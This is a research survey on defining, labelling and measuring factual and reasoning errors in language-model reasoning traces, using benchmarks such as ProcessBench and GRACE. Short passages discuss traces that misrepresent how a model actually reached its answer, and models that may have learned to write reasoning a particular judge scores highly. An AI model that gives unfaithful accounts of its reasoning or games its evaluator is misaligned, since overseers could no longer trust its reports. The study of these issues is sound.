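# Detecting and measuring factual errors inside language-model reasoning traces

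## What counts as a factual error in a reasoning trace

A large language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out their working before they reply. Researchers call this visible intermediate text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C, which may include supplied documents, and returns the trace T and the answer A. The trace is often far longer than the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the traces that the open model QwQ-32B wrote for competition mathematics problems into about 456 segments per problem, most of them single sentences.

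A reasoning trace can contain invented facts and arithmetic mistakes even when the final answer is right. To find these errors, experts label steps by hand, programs redo the arithmetic, and search systems compare claims with sources. Other language models judge the trace, and statistical detectors use the model's internal activity or repeated samples. Before using any of these methods, researchers must decide what counts as an error, and they have made that decision differently.

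Most training and testing does not score the trace. Wang and colleagues distinguish an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole output, from a process reward model, which scores each step. They also describe the verifiable reward, a simple deterministic function that usually marks the outcome right or wrong. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines what happens to false statements under group relative policy optimisation, a common training method that scores outcomes. The training program samples several traces with answers for one question, scores the final answers, and compares each score with the others in the group. It then makes the better-scoring outputs more probable, including their traces. In the paper's example, the correct answer is Mount Everest, but the trace places the mountain in Arizona and gives its height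 as 3,000 metres. Because the answer earns the reward, the training update reinforces the whole output, including the false statements.

Answer-only testing misses reasoning errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. Of the 154 solutions with the correct answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning.

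### An invented trace

Suppose someone asks how old Marie Curie was when she received her second Nobel Prize. The six-sentence trace below is invented and contains several kinds of error. Its final answer is 44.

| | Sentence | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867. | born in 1867 | born in Kraków |
| 2 | Her second Nobel Prize, for physics, came in 1911. | came in 1911 | was for physics |
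| 3 | No, it was for chemistry. | was for chemistry | |
| 4 | 1911 − 1867 = 44. | the subtraction | |
| 5 | Her birthday, 7 November, precedes the December ceremony, so she was 44. | birthday on 7 November; ceremony in December; aged 44 | |
| 6 | That was seven years after her first prize, in 1903. | first prize in 1903 | seven years later |

The answer is right. According to the Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie*, she was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867 and won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911. So sentence 1 gives the wrong city, sentence 2 gives the wrong subject, which sentence 3 corrects, and the figure in sentence 6 is one year too low.

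### Kinds of error

A factual error is a false claim about the world, such as the claimed birth in Kraków. Many papers call this a hallucination, but the meaning of that word varies. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), found that most authors use it for both nonsense and departures from a source, while some use it only for the latter.

A calculation error is a false numerical or algebraic result. Sentence 6 contains one, since 1911 − 1903 is 8, but the subtraction never appears in the trace. A program that searches for equations would find only the one in sentence 4, which is correct, while a fact-checker would probably record sentence 6 as a factual error about Curie's life. Since both labels fit, a study that reports calculation errors and factual errors separately needs a rule for such cases.

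An inference is invalid when its conclusion does not follow from what came before, even if every statement involved is true. If sentence 5 were deleted from the Curie trace, the model would go straight from the subtraction to "so she was 44". That conclusion would still be true, but subtracting the years gives her age only if her birthday had already passed, and without the date she might have been 43. The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "logic-based hallucination", in which the content may be factually correct but the reasoning is faulty. Checking each sentence separately against an encyclopedia will not find this kind of error.

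A context-unfaithful step is one that the supplied documents contradict or fail to support, whether or not it is true of the world. If the user had attached a biography that misprinted the birthplace as Kraków, Sentence 1 would be false but faithful to its context, and a trace that gave "Warsaw" would be true but unfaithful. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish this kind of fault from a bad inference, though one false step can be both. Their example is the false step that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question mentions that he died in 1955, the step is ungrounded, their word for a conflict with the given information. If earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because those premises lead to 1955.

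All of these concern whether the written text is right. Process faithfulness is whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. A model might have recalled "44" from a memorised biography and written out the subtraction without using it. Sentences 4 and 5 would then be true, but the trace would misrepresent the computation. The reverse also happens, as when a model relies on a wrong date and states it in the trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls the two properties validity and faithfulness, and also notes that a faithful trace can be incorrect. One can test validity by checking the steps, using recalculation or proof checking where the subject allows it, and faithfulness by altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many papers use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with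 the question and the previous steps, while others use it to mean an accurate picture of the model's internal process.

### Recording where an error came from

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, proposes a five-field record to show what became of an error as well as what kind it was. U marks an unsupported premise, I an invalid local inference, and P (propagation) a later step that depends on a confirmed error. C marks a contradiction between the final answer and the visible trace, and A marks an action that breaks a policy fixed in advance, such as releasing an unchecked answer. Each field is 1 for a confirmed failure, 0 for one the evaluator has ruled out, and ⊥ when the evidence is insufficient, for instance because the provider hides the trace.

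The first worked case is an arithmetic problem about the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The trace gives 1024 mod 33 as 29 instead of 1, gets the other three remainders wrong too, and multiplies the four wrong values together, so I = 1 and P = 1. The final answer, 27 instead of 3, agrees with the faulty working, so C = 0. So agreement between a trace and its answer is not evidence that either is right. In the second case, a trace correctly shows that each of two pairs of statements is enough to determine a number, wrongly accepts a third pair as sufficient, and then selects an option that contradicts its earlier results. No later step depends on the error, so P = 0, but I and C are both 1.

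The Curie trace would get U = 1 for Kraków and for physics, I = 1 for the seven years, and P = 0 because nothing later in the trace uses any of the three. C is also 0, and A stays at ⊥ because no release policy applies.

People can apply the scheme fairly consistently. Two coders independently labelled 48 traces containing 334 steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.653 for unsupported premises, 0.730 for invalid inferences and 0.858 for propagation. Agreement was therefore lowest on whether a premise has support, the judgement closest to ordinary fact-checking. The test was small, both coders belonged to the research group, and the traces had already been divided into steps.

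### False, unsupported and undecided

Support is harder to judge than truth in one respect, because it depends on what the checker is allowed to consult. Yu and colleagues sort claims into supported, unsupported and unknown, and the right label depends on the task. If an answer has to rest on a supplied document, a claim that the document does not back is a failure, and the checker doesn't need to search further. In an open search, failing to find a claim leaves it unknown. For example, "Curie slept badly the night before the ceremony" may be true, but no checker can settle it unless somebody wrote it down.

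"False" is the strongest of the three verdicts because it requires evidence against the claim. Some studies combine it with a weaker verdict. For example, Atmakuru and Goyal define a hallucination as a statement judged false against either world knowledge or a given set of documents, so what their measure counts varies by dataset.

The measured error rate depends on how the checker treats claims it can neither confirm nor refute. A checker given only the facts quoted above from the Nobel page, with no information about the ceremony, can refute three of the eleven claims in the Curie trace and confirm six. It can't settle the other two, both of which are true: that the ceremony took place in December, and that Curie was 44 at the time, which depends on the ceremony's date. The error rate is 3 of 11 (27%) if the checker accepts these two claims, 3 of 9 (33%) if it excludes them, and 5 of 11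 (45%) if it counts them as errors.

Human judges are also undecided on some cases. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) gave three bilingual annotators per language a "borderline" option for reasoning that was imprecise or debatable but not clearly wrong. For translation from English into Spanish, a majority of annotators confirmed 29 of 58 suspected errors and rejected 22. Two more counted as errors only if borderline votes did, and five ended in a tie. The automatic detector was therefore right 50% of the time if borderline votes are excluded and 53% if they are included, with neither figure counting the ties as errors.

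### The unit of counting

Even with every verdict settled, the Curie trace has no single error rate. Three of its six sentences contain something false, which is 50%. If the physics error is excused because it is withdrawn in sentence 3, the rate is 2 of 6, or 33%. Counting all false claims instead of sentences gives 3 of 11, or 27%, and counting traces gives 1 of 1, or 100%. A paper could accurately report any of these as "the hallucination rate".

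Someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, even though claims look like the natural unit because they are the smallest things that can be true or false. An extractor that listed "the birthday precedes the ceremony" separately in sentence 5 would find twelve claims. Steps also have no fixed boundaries. Lee and Hockenmaier describe the usual practice of cutting at sentence ends or blank lines, which makes the unit depend on the model's formatting. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues cut inside a sentence when its clauses do different jobs, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Yu and colleagues warn that merging a correct operation with a faulty one obscures where the error began. If the model had written sentences 2 and 3 as one, the Curie trace would have five steps, and an annotator would have to decide whether "for physics, no, for chemistry" counts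 as a false step.

Some steps are correct only if an earlier mistake is accepted. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a trace that drops a pair of parentheses at step 2 while simplifying a logical expression. Some later steps evaluate the altered expression correctly, but it is no longer the expression in the problem. The paper's solution is to discard everything after the first incorrect step. This gives clean labels for training a detector but makes the data useless for estimating how much of a trace is wrong. The Curie trace, for example, would be cut to its first sentence, and its error rate by sentence would be 100%.

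### Errors that the trace takes back

The retracted claim about the physics prize is the most contentious item in the example. A retracted error is a false claim that the same trace later withdraws or corrects. Reasoning models produce many of them because their training encourages them to try an approach, check it for problems and backtrack. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues counted 19.1 local checks per trace, where a local check is a model's re-examination of a step soon after writing it.

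Yeadon and colleagues count a false claim as an error even if the model later corrects it. Bao and Carpuat label a persistent mistake ERROR and a corrected one FIXED-LATER, and they exclude the corrected mistakes from their analysis. The instructions for *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to explanation, call for separate counts of contradictions that are never resolved in the trace and mistakes that the model explicitly recognises. Atmakuru and Goyal call traces that retract their false claims "technically completely factual", but still collect those claims as hallucinations because their experiments show that models memorise retracted falsehoods about as strongly as other falsehoods.

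The argument for excusing false claims that are later retracted is that they are not part of the trace's final position. Nobody calls a mathematician's scratch paper dishonest because it contains dead ends. A trace can contain false steps and still be right as a whole, which is what matters to a user deciding whether to trust the conclusion. Evidence on the effects of errors also supports this view. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues mapped which steps fed into which in traces from three reasoning models, using a language model to judge correctness. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% never connected to the final answer, 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

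But that argument would also excuse the Kraków birthplace, which never reaches the answer either, even though the model never withdraws it. If harmlessness is the test, it excuses the seven years too, and the Curie trace has an error rate of zero, although someone who reads it to learn about Curie will come away with two false beliefs. Explicit withdrawal is a better ground for leniency, but it is hard to apply because a model that writes "wait" is not always correcting a mistake. In the same study, the judge rated 64% of the statements that models went back on as already correct. It rated 84% of the replacements as correct, which leaves about one in six wrong. A counter that treated every reversal as the repair of an error would count some correct statements as errors and accept some false replacements as corrections.

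Suppositions need separate treatment. A proof by contradiction begins by assuming something false on purpose, and a search through cases assumes one possibility after another, most of which fail. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 related to case search in 1,260 traces, and argue that evaluators should treat deliberate errors that follow from a false assumption differently from ordinary ones. The distinction can depend on a single word. If the prize was for chemistry, "the prize was for physics" is a factual error even if the next sentence drops the claim, but adding "suppose" before it makes it an assumption.

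When six people marked 18 traces in a pilot for the physics study and then discussed the results, they disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning. Less expert readers have similar trouble. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a paper on tools for diagnosing traces, struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the reasoning corrected itself or branched.

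The most useful reports would give the error count both with and without retracted errors, which takes four extra words for the Curie trace.

### Scoring a detector

Once people agree on which items are erroneous, they can score a detector against those labels. Suppose 20 of 100 traces contain an error, and a detector flags 15 of those 20 but also mistakenly flags 8 of the other 80.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of erroneous items that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Specificity is the share of clean items that it doesn't flag, here 72 of 80, or 0.90. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has perfect sensitivity and one that flags nothing has perfect specificity. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two measures, here 0.825. Either of those extreme detectors would score 0.5 on it, although the one that flags nothing would have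 a plain accuracy of 80%.

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are justified. Precision here is 15 of 23, or 0.65. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), which comes to 0.70. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector needs both to be high to get a high F1.

F1 also depends on the proportion of traces that contain errors, which makes it unreliable for comparing studies. If the same detector, with sensitivity 0.75 and specificity 0.90, runs on a set where 80 traces have errors and 20 are clean, it flags 60 erroneous traces and 2 clean ones. Precision rises to 0.97 and F1 to 0.85, even though the detector is unchanged and its balanced accuracy is still 0.825.

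For localisation, the detector must also identify the step that contains the error. If it picks the right step in 9 of its 15 correct flags, exact localisation is 9 out of 20 erroneous traces, or 0.45. Yeadon and colleagues also divide by all erroneous traces, so missed and misplaced errors both count as failures. They record whether a misplaced flag falls before or after the first error. A detector that flagged sentence 2 of the Curie trace would have found a real falsehood but would still be scored as late, because sentence 1 is already wrong.

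The annotators' labels are less certain than such a score suggests. In the physics pilot, pairs of annotators agreed on whether a trace contained an error 86% of the time. They named the same step as the first error 43% of the time and came within one step of each other 64% of the time.

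## Steps labelled by human annotators

Researchers usually score an automatic error detector against labels from people who have read the traces step by step. Even experts often disagree about where an error lies, so the scores depend on how the labelling team split the traces into steps, worded its rules and settled disagreements.

The first large open collection was PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, mostly from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. One model wrote all the solutions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the neutral label let the researchers decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. The team avoided solutions with obvious errors because feedback on those is less valuable for training. Labelling was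 so expensive that they could not test their selection choices at full scale.

### From a trace to a set of labels

Annotators need separate steps to label, but models do not divide their solutions uniformly. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a test of 3,400 mathematics solutions, they found that splitting at blank lines left some solutions in incomplete fragments and others in long paragraphs containing several operations. They removed the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones at logical boundaries. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, avoided the problem by telling models to number their steps and cite a supplied passage for each.

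Annotation rules differ on what makes a step wrong. Zheng and colleagues list calculation mistakes, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions, and leave other errors to the annotator's expertise. Pham and colleagues count a step as faithful only if the supplied passages state or imply every claim it introduces.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) splits the labelling of its dataset, REVEAL, into two tasks, because reading for logic and reading for facts interfere with each other. In one task, annotators decide whether a step follows from the previous ones, assuming all the facts are right. In the other, they compare factual statements with paragraphs from Wikipedia. The paper gives the example of a trace that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and California's at 39.24 million, then concludes that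 Texas has more people. The conclusion counts as logically correct even though the Texas figure is wrong.

When several people label the same trace, the team needs a procedure for disagreements. Zheng and colleagues started with three annotators and added a fourth and fifth if needed until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three never agreed. For *LSR-Ben*, a test of science and logic solutions, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators read each other's reasons over two rounds, and dropped about 15% of solutions. Pham and colleagues used pairs of annotators, and a fifth person decided disputes after talking to both. Jacovi and colleagues collected five labels per item and moved the whole answer to a separate set if fewer than three annotators agreed on a label for any step. This happened to 18% of answers. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), whose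 paper *VisualPRM* includes a benchmark of solutions to questions about images, instead reread about 10% of each batch and returned the batch if they found mistakes.

Discarding disputes gives cleaner labels, but it also removes many of the cases that a detector would find hardest. The choice of traces introduces a larger distortion, as the table shows. It includes DeltaBench, a dataset of long traces from He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*

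| Dataset | Labelled material | Errors marked | Choice of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions | up to the first | solutions without obvious errors |
| REVEAL | 4,207 steps in 1,226 answers | all, with one exception for logic | random questions from four test sets |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | first | equal numbers of right and wrong final answers |
| DeltaBench | 1,236 traces | all | traces likely to contain an error |
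| VisualProcessBench | 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions | all | a controlled mix of questions and models |
| GRACE test set | 2,044 steps in 437 traces | all | traces on which model judges disagreed |
| LSR-Ben | 3,595 solutions | first | a balance of sound and flawed reasoning |

Human step labels can show that a particular step is wrong, what kind of mistake it is, and which of two detectors finds more of the mistakes in the same traces. Estimating how often models make errors in ordinary use also requires traces that are a fair sample of that use. Only REVEAL comes close to such a sample, and its traces come from models that were already old in 2024.

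### The first error or every error

Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error so that annotators don't have to judge later steps, which may be correct only if the mistake is accepted. A detector therefore only has to return one number, the position of the first wrong step or −1 if there is none. Sun and colleagues adopted this rule for the same reason.

Teams differ in how they label the steps after the first error. The PRM800K annotators stopped at the first error, as Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, so the later steps have no labels. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators identified the first significant error, and every later step was then labelled "incorrect". In the Curie trace, the ProcessBench rule would mark only sentence 1, which gives Kraków as the birthplace. The AutoPRM rule would label all six sentences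 incorrect, including the correct subtraction, if the annotator considered the birthplace error significant. An annotator marking every error would mark sentences 1, 2 and 6.

Later steps are ambiguous only when they depend on the error, and many factual claims don't. Curie's birthplace has no bearing on whether her second prize was for physics, so an annotator can judge both. Once a trace contains a logical error, Jacovi and colleagues leave the logic of later steps undefined, but they still check the facts in those steps.

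The first-error rule is less suitable for models that correct themselves. Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that because recent models can repair their own reasoning, testing only whether a detector finds the first wrong step may produce false negatives. If a model makes a mistake in step 3, corrects it in step 4 and then makes another in step 20 that ruins the answer, the label is step 3. A detector that ignores the corrected mistake and flags step 20 gets no credit. In their benchmark, annotators marked 7,691 steps as incorrect. The first-error rule keeps at most one per solution, so it would have left out at least 4,825 of them, or 63%.

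Gan and colleagues give the same objection a mathematical form. After each step, the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. Step t breaks valid reasoning with probability α and repairs faulty reasoning with probability β, so the probability p that the reasoning is valid changes as follows:

p(t) = (1 − α) · p(t−1) + β · (1 − p(t−1))

If p is 0.5 before a step with α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, it rises to 0.75. The first-error rule is equivalent to setting β to zero, so p falls to 0.45 and can never rise again. The team found few public labels for steps after an error, so they had a language model label about 10,000 pairs of steps to check their repair estimates.

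Attempts to repair errors often fail, though. He et al. had annotators mark each place where a model re-examined its work, and about 68% of these reflections did not help the model reach the right answer.

Annotators who mark every error also need a rule for errors that the trace later corrects. One question in GRACE states that it is fraud to call an item sound and sell it while knowing it is defective. The question then includes an accusation of fraud against a man who knew very little about the condition of the bicycle he sold. The model's first step treats the accusation as correct. Its second step states that he did not know about the defect, and the model then chooses the right answer. The annotators marked the first step unfaithful and the second faithful. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a compatible rule for a language model that labels steps, under which a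 step can be "good" if it corrects an earlier mistake.

### ProcessBench: wrong steps behind right answers

Zheng and colleagues published ProcessBench in December 2024. They took problems from four existing test sets, collected solutions from twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families, and selected equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics. Among the solutions with right answers, the share containing a wrong step rose steeply as the problems got harder.

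| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | First three annotators unanimous: flawed solutions | First three annotators unanimous: sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | competition | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Balancing the set by final answer does not by itself distort these shares, because each one is calculated within the right-answer group. But the shares describe small and mid-sized models from 2024, and they exclude solutions that annotators could not settle. The corresponding figure was 16% for the three frontier models in the 2026 physics study, which used different material. The last two columns show that annotators found it harder to agree on flawed solutions than on sound ones, and harder still as the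 problems became more advanced.

ProcessBench defines "F1" as the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often a detector identifies exactly the right step in flawed solutions, and how often it finds no error in sound ones. Unlike the usual F1, this score does not depend on the proportion of flawed solutions.

In 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The best existing process reward model scored only 42.1, but one that the team trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5. Several of the weaker reward models had learned from automatically estimated labels, which suggests that the human labels were worth paying for.

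Sun and colleagues ran newer models on the same test in 2026. With extended reasoning, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1, while the best process reward model had improved to 78.3. None of them beat o1-mini's earlier score, but the two teams ran separate set-ups, so a gap of three or four points means little. The labels may also be lowering scores. A detector gets no credit for flagging the step next to the labelled one, and Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong, particularly on Olympiad problems.

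### GRACE: steps checked against supplied documents

Much ordinary reasoning consists of drawing conclusions from documents, and Pham and colleagues built GRACE to find context-unfaithful steps in it. They used two sets of multi-hop questions (MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA), which require connecting facts from several passages, and two sets of logic questions from law-school, business-school and civil-service exams (ReClor and LogiQA). They removed more than half of the logic questions because these could not be answered from the passage alone. Ten models then wrote about 160,000 traces. Eight were open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

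The researchers derived the error categories from the data. A language model criticised a sample of traces in its own words and flagged over 30,000 steps. Software grouped the criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight categories. When they repeated the process with a different model as critic, they got the same eight categories. The examples below are from the paper.

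| Category | Fault in the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-hop questions* | | |
| Groundedness violation | no passage supports the claim | a director died in Rome, inferred from his film being Italian |
| Contradiction | a passage states the opposite | the Russians won at Borodino, where the passage has the French winning |
| Confusion | a real detail attached to the wrong thing | Finland uses a Dutch word for a type of college |
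| Evidence neglect | information called missing when it is there | no date for the Circus Maximus |
| *Logic questions* | | |
| Reversed reasoning | a condition turned around | inability to unite is necessary for influence, where the passage requires unity |
| Wrong argument reading | the passage's point misread | Napoleon belonged to the alliance against him |
| Rule violation | a stated constraint broken | Berto goes to Canada, which the passage rules out |
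| Overreaching claim | a conclusion too strong for its premises | "almost all" advances become "every" advance |

Three model judges then labelled every step of the 160,000 traces. Traces where they largely agreed became training data, and the researchers drew the test set from traces where they disagreed. Two pairs of human annotators labelled separate shares of these traces. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 on whether a step was faithful and 0.75 on the category of error. This is high, perhaps partly because they could first reject a trace as unsuitable. Jacovi and colleagues report lower agreement on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, with 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, although their factual labels had four possible values instead of two.

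In the test set, 44.0% of steps were unfaithful on MuSiQue and 49.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 29.4% on LogiQA and 30.8% on ReClor. Pham and colleagues suggest that every link between passages gives a model another chance to go wrong. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

**None of these figures estimates how common errors are.** The team picked test traces on which the judges disagreed, which excludes traces that every judge passed or that every judge faulted in the same way. The direction of the resulting bias is unknown, and the bias may differ between models because two of the three judges had written some of the traces. The paper's comparisons between models, such as an unfaithful-step rate of 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 16.1% for Gemma-4-31B, have the same weakness.

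Some of the steps labelled unfaithful are true. One model was asked for the main airport of the city where a footballer's team was based. It stated from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is correct but appears in none of the passages.

The researchers also tested how well language models reproduce the human labels. They report standard F1 scores, averaged over the four datasets.

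| Judge | F1, faithful or not | F1, category of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

Judges did better when given the list of categories. Without it, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8. The test consists of cases on which model judges disagreed, so the same models would probably score higher on a random sample of traces.

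In the last experiment, the team trained three small Qwen3 models on the source questions, first with a reward for the answer alone and then with an added reward for the share of steps that a GRACE-trained model classified as faithful. A separate judge, Qwen3.5-27B, measured the percentage of faithful steps.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step reward |
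|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model's score on multi-hop answers rose from 17.7 to 39.1, while its reasoning became less faithful. This would be expected if training reinforces whatever text precedes a right answer, but the middle-sized model did not show the same pattern. The gains in the last column are harder to interpret because the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, had helped label the data behind the step reward. The models may therefore have partly learned to produce reasoning that this judge scores highly. Scores from a second judge, Gemma-4-31B, showed the same pattern at all three sizes, but a closely related model had also helped label the data.

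### Facts from outside the documents

REVEAL is closer to ordinary fact-checking because its models answered without source documents. Jacovi and colleagues retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs for each factual step and asked annotators whether the text supported it. In the main set, the text fully supported 43.8% of these steps and neither supported nor contradicted 38.6%. It partially supported or contradicted the rest.

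The researchers then checked 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the true ones, the paragraph was relevant, but the annotator would have needed further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. In six cases, the search had returned an irrelevant paragraph. If the 40 were typical, about 18% of all factual steps would be both unsupported and false, though the sample is small and the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 24%. Treating every unsupported step as an error would roughly double that 18% estimate.

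Sun and colleagues collected solutions from 15 models to university-level questions in physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, along with five kinds of logic problem. They call a false claim about the world a "knowledge-based error" and, unlike this report, use "factual error" to mean a contradiction of information in the question. Knowledge-based errors were the first error in 43.5% of flawed biology solutions but only 13.0% of flawed chemistry solutions, where calculation errors were the most common first error, at 46.5%. Annotators marked only the first error in each solution, so these figures exclude false facts that follow a bad calculation.

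Model judges did worse here than on mathematics. The best of them, Gemini-3.8-flash, averaged 64.4 F1, compared with 84.4 on ProcessBench, which uses the same kind of F1. Process reward models, which had mostly been trained on mathematics, were particularly weak at detecting false facts. When the first error was knowledge-based, the four best process reward models missed it 67% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the four best general language models. But the general language models more often flagged an earlier step by mistake, in 24% of cases compared with 14% for the process reward models.

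### Cost, expertise and length

Labelling short solutions can be cheap. Wang, Gao and colleagues employed 13 people for three days at about 37 dollars a day each, or roughly 50 cents per solution. The price was low partly because the quality control consisted of spot checks. If the annotators worked eight-hour days, they spent about 42 seconds on each step. Sun and colleagues paid each annotator 2 dollars per solution for about ten minutes' work. Three annotators labelled each solution, so the 3,595 solutions that were kept would have taken about 1,800 hours and cost about 21,600 dollars.

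Even paid annotators sometimes lack the necessary expertise. The mathematicians who worked on ProcessBench hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Even with that help, the annotators failed to agree on almost a third of the solutions. Annotators checking work on an unsolved problem would have no reference solution to consult. Expertise was also an issue in REVEAL, where the factual steps that annotators disagreed on often required world knowledge or specialised knowledge, which was among the most common complications.

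At 42 seconds per step, one person would need more than five hours to label a trace of 456 segments, the average length for QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, and a second annotator would double the total labour. The traces in GRACE average fewer than five steps, so the high agreement between its annotators may not carry over to the output of a reasoning model.

He et al. (2025) studied longer traces, averaging 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words), and had them labelled by section instead of by step. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task, and annotators with master's degrees or doctorates labelled the sections. The best judge tested, GPT-4-turbo, reached an F1 of only 40.8 at finding the faulty sections, and the judges' scores fell as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 to 4,000–7,000 tokens. Labelling by section reduces an annotator's work to about 16 judgements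 per trace, but each judgement covers about 276 tokens. Annotators recorded only the first wrong step in a faulty section, so a second error in the same section has no separate label.

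## Claims extracted from traces and checked against sources

Labelling long traces by hand is slow, and much of the work of finding factual errors is looking things up. Language models and search engines can do that part. One model extracts a list of claims from the trace, a search engine finds pages about each claim, and a model compares the claim with the pages.

The method comes from work on finished answers. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) breaks a long text into atomic facts and measures the share that a source supports. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counts only verifiable claims. According to Atmakuru and Goyal, researchers now use such tools to score individual sentences of reasoning traces during training. A finished biography consists almost entirely of assertions, but a trace also contains plans, doubts, false starts and repetitions of the question, which a pipeline has to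 deal with first.

### From a trace to a list of claims

The first stage drops sentences that make no verifiable claim. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* uses GPT-5 to identify them, keeping sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and dropping ones like "This seems reasonable." Verifiable sentences include logical and mathematical claims as well as facts about the world. In a test on 13 traces, 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences were verifiable, so about 42% needed no check.

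Next, a model rewrites what is left as claims that make sense on their own. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking to Recall* to find out why reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They combined the first two stages in a single instruction to Gemini-2.5-Pro. They defined a fact as a complete sentence that states specific information and needs no further context. Plans, reasoning steps, interpretations of the question and isolated names do not count. One of their examples of a non-fact is "The year is 2001", presumably because it does not say what happened in 2001.

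*CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts claims while the model is still reasoning, so that it can correct an error before later steps build on it. After each paragraph, an extraction model receives the question and the new paragraph and lists the explicit factual claims that help to answer the question. It must not add claims or list two with similar meanings. In the Curie trace, it would probably skip the birthplace, which has no bearing on her age. Leaving out such claims is reasonable for a tool meant to improve answers, but an error rate based on the list would not describe the whole trace.

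Xu and colleagues withhold the earlier paragraphs from the extraction model to keep out noise from previous steps, but this makes it harder to tell what a pronoun refers to. The extractor sometimes produced poor claims, so they collected several lists of claims for the same paragraph and had GPT-4o-mini pick the best and worst based on relevance, clear wording without vague pronouns, and lack of redundancy. They then trained the extractor on 2,351 of these comparisons. In most cases, this improved final answers more than similar training for the correction model, which suggests that the quality of the claims limits the later steps.

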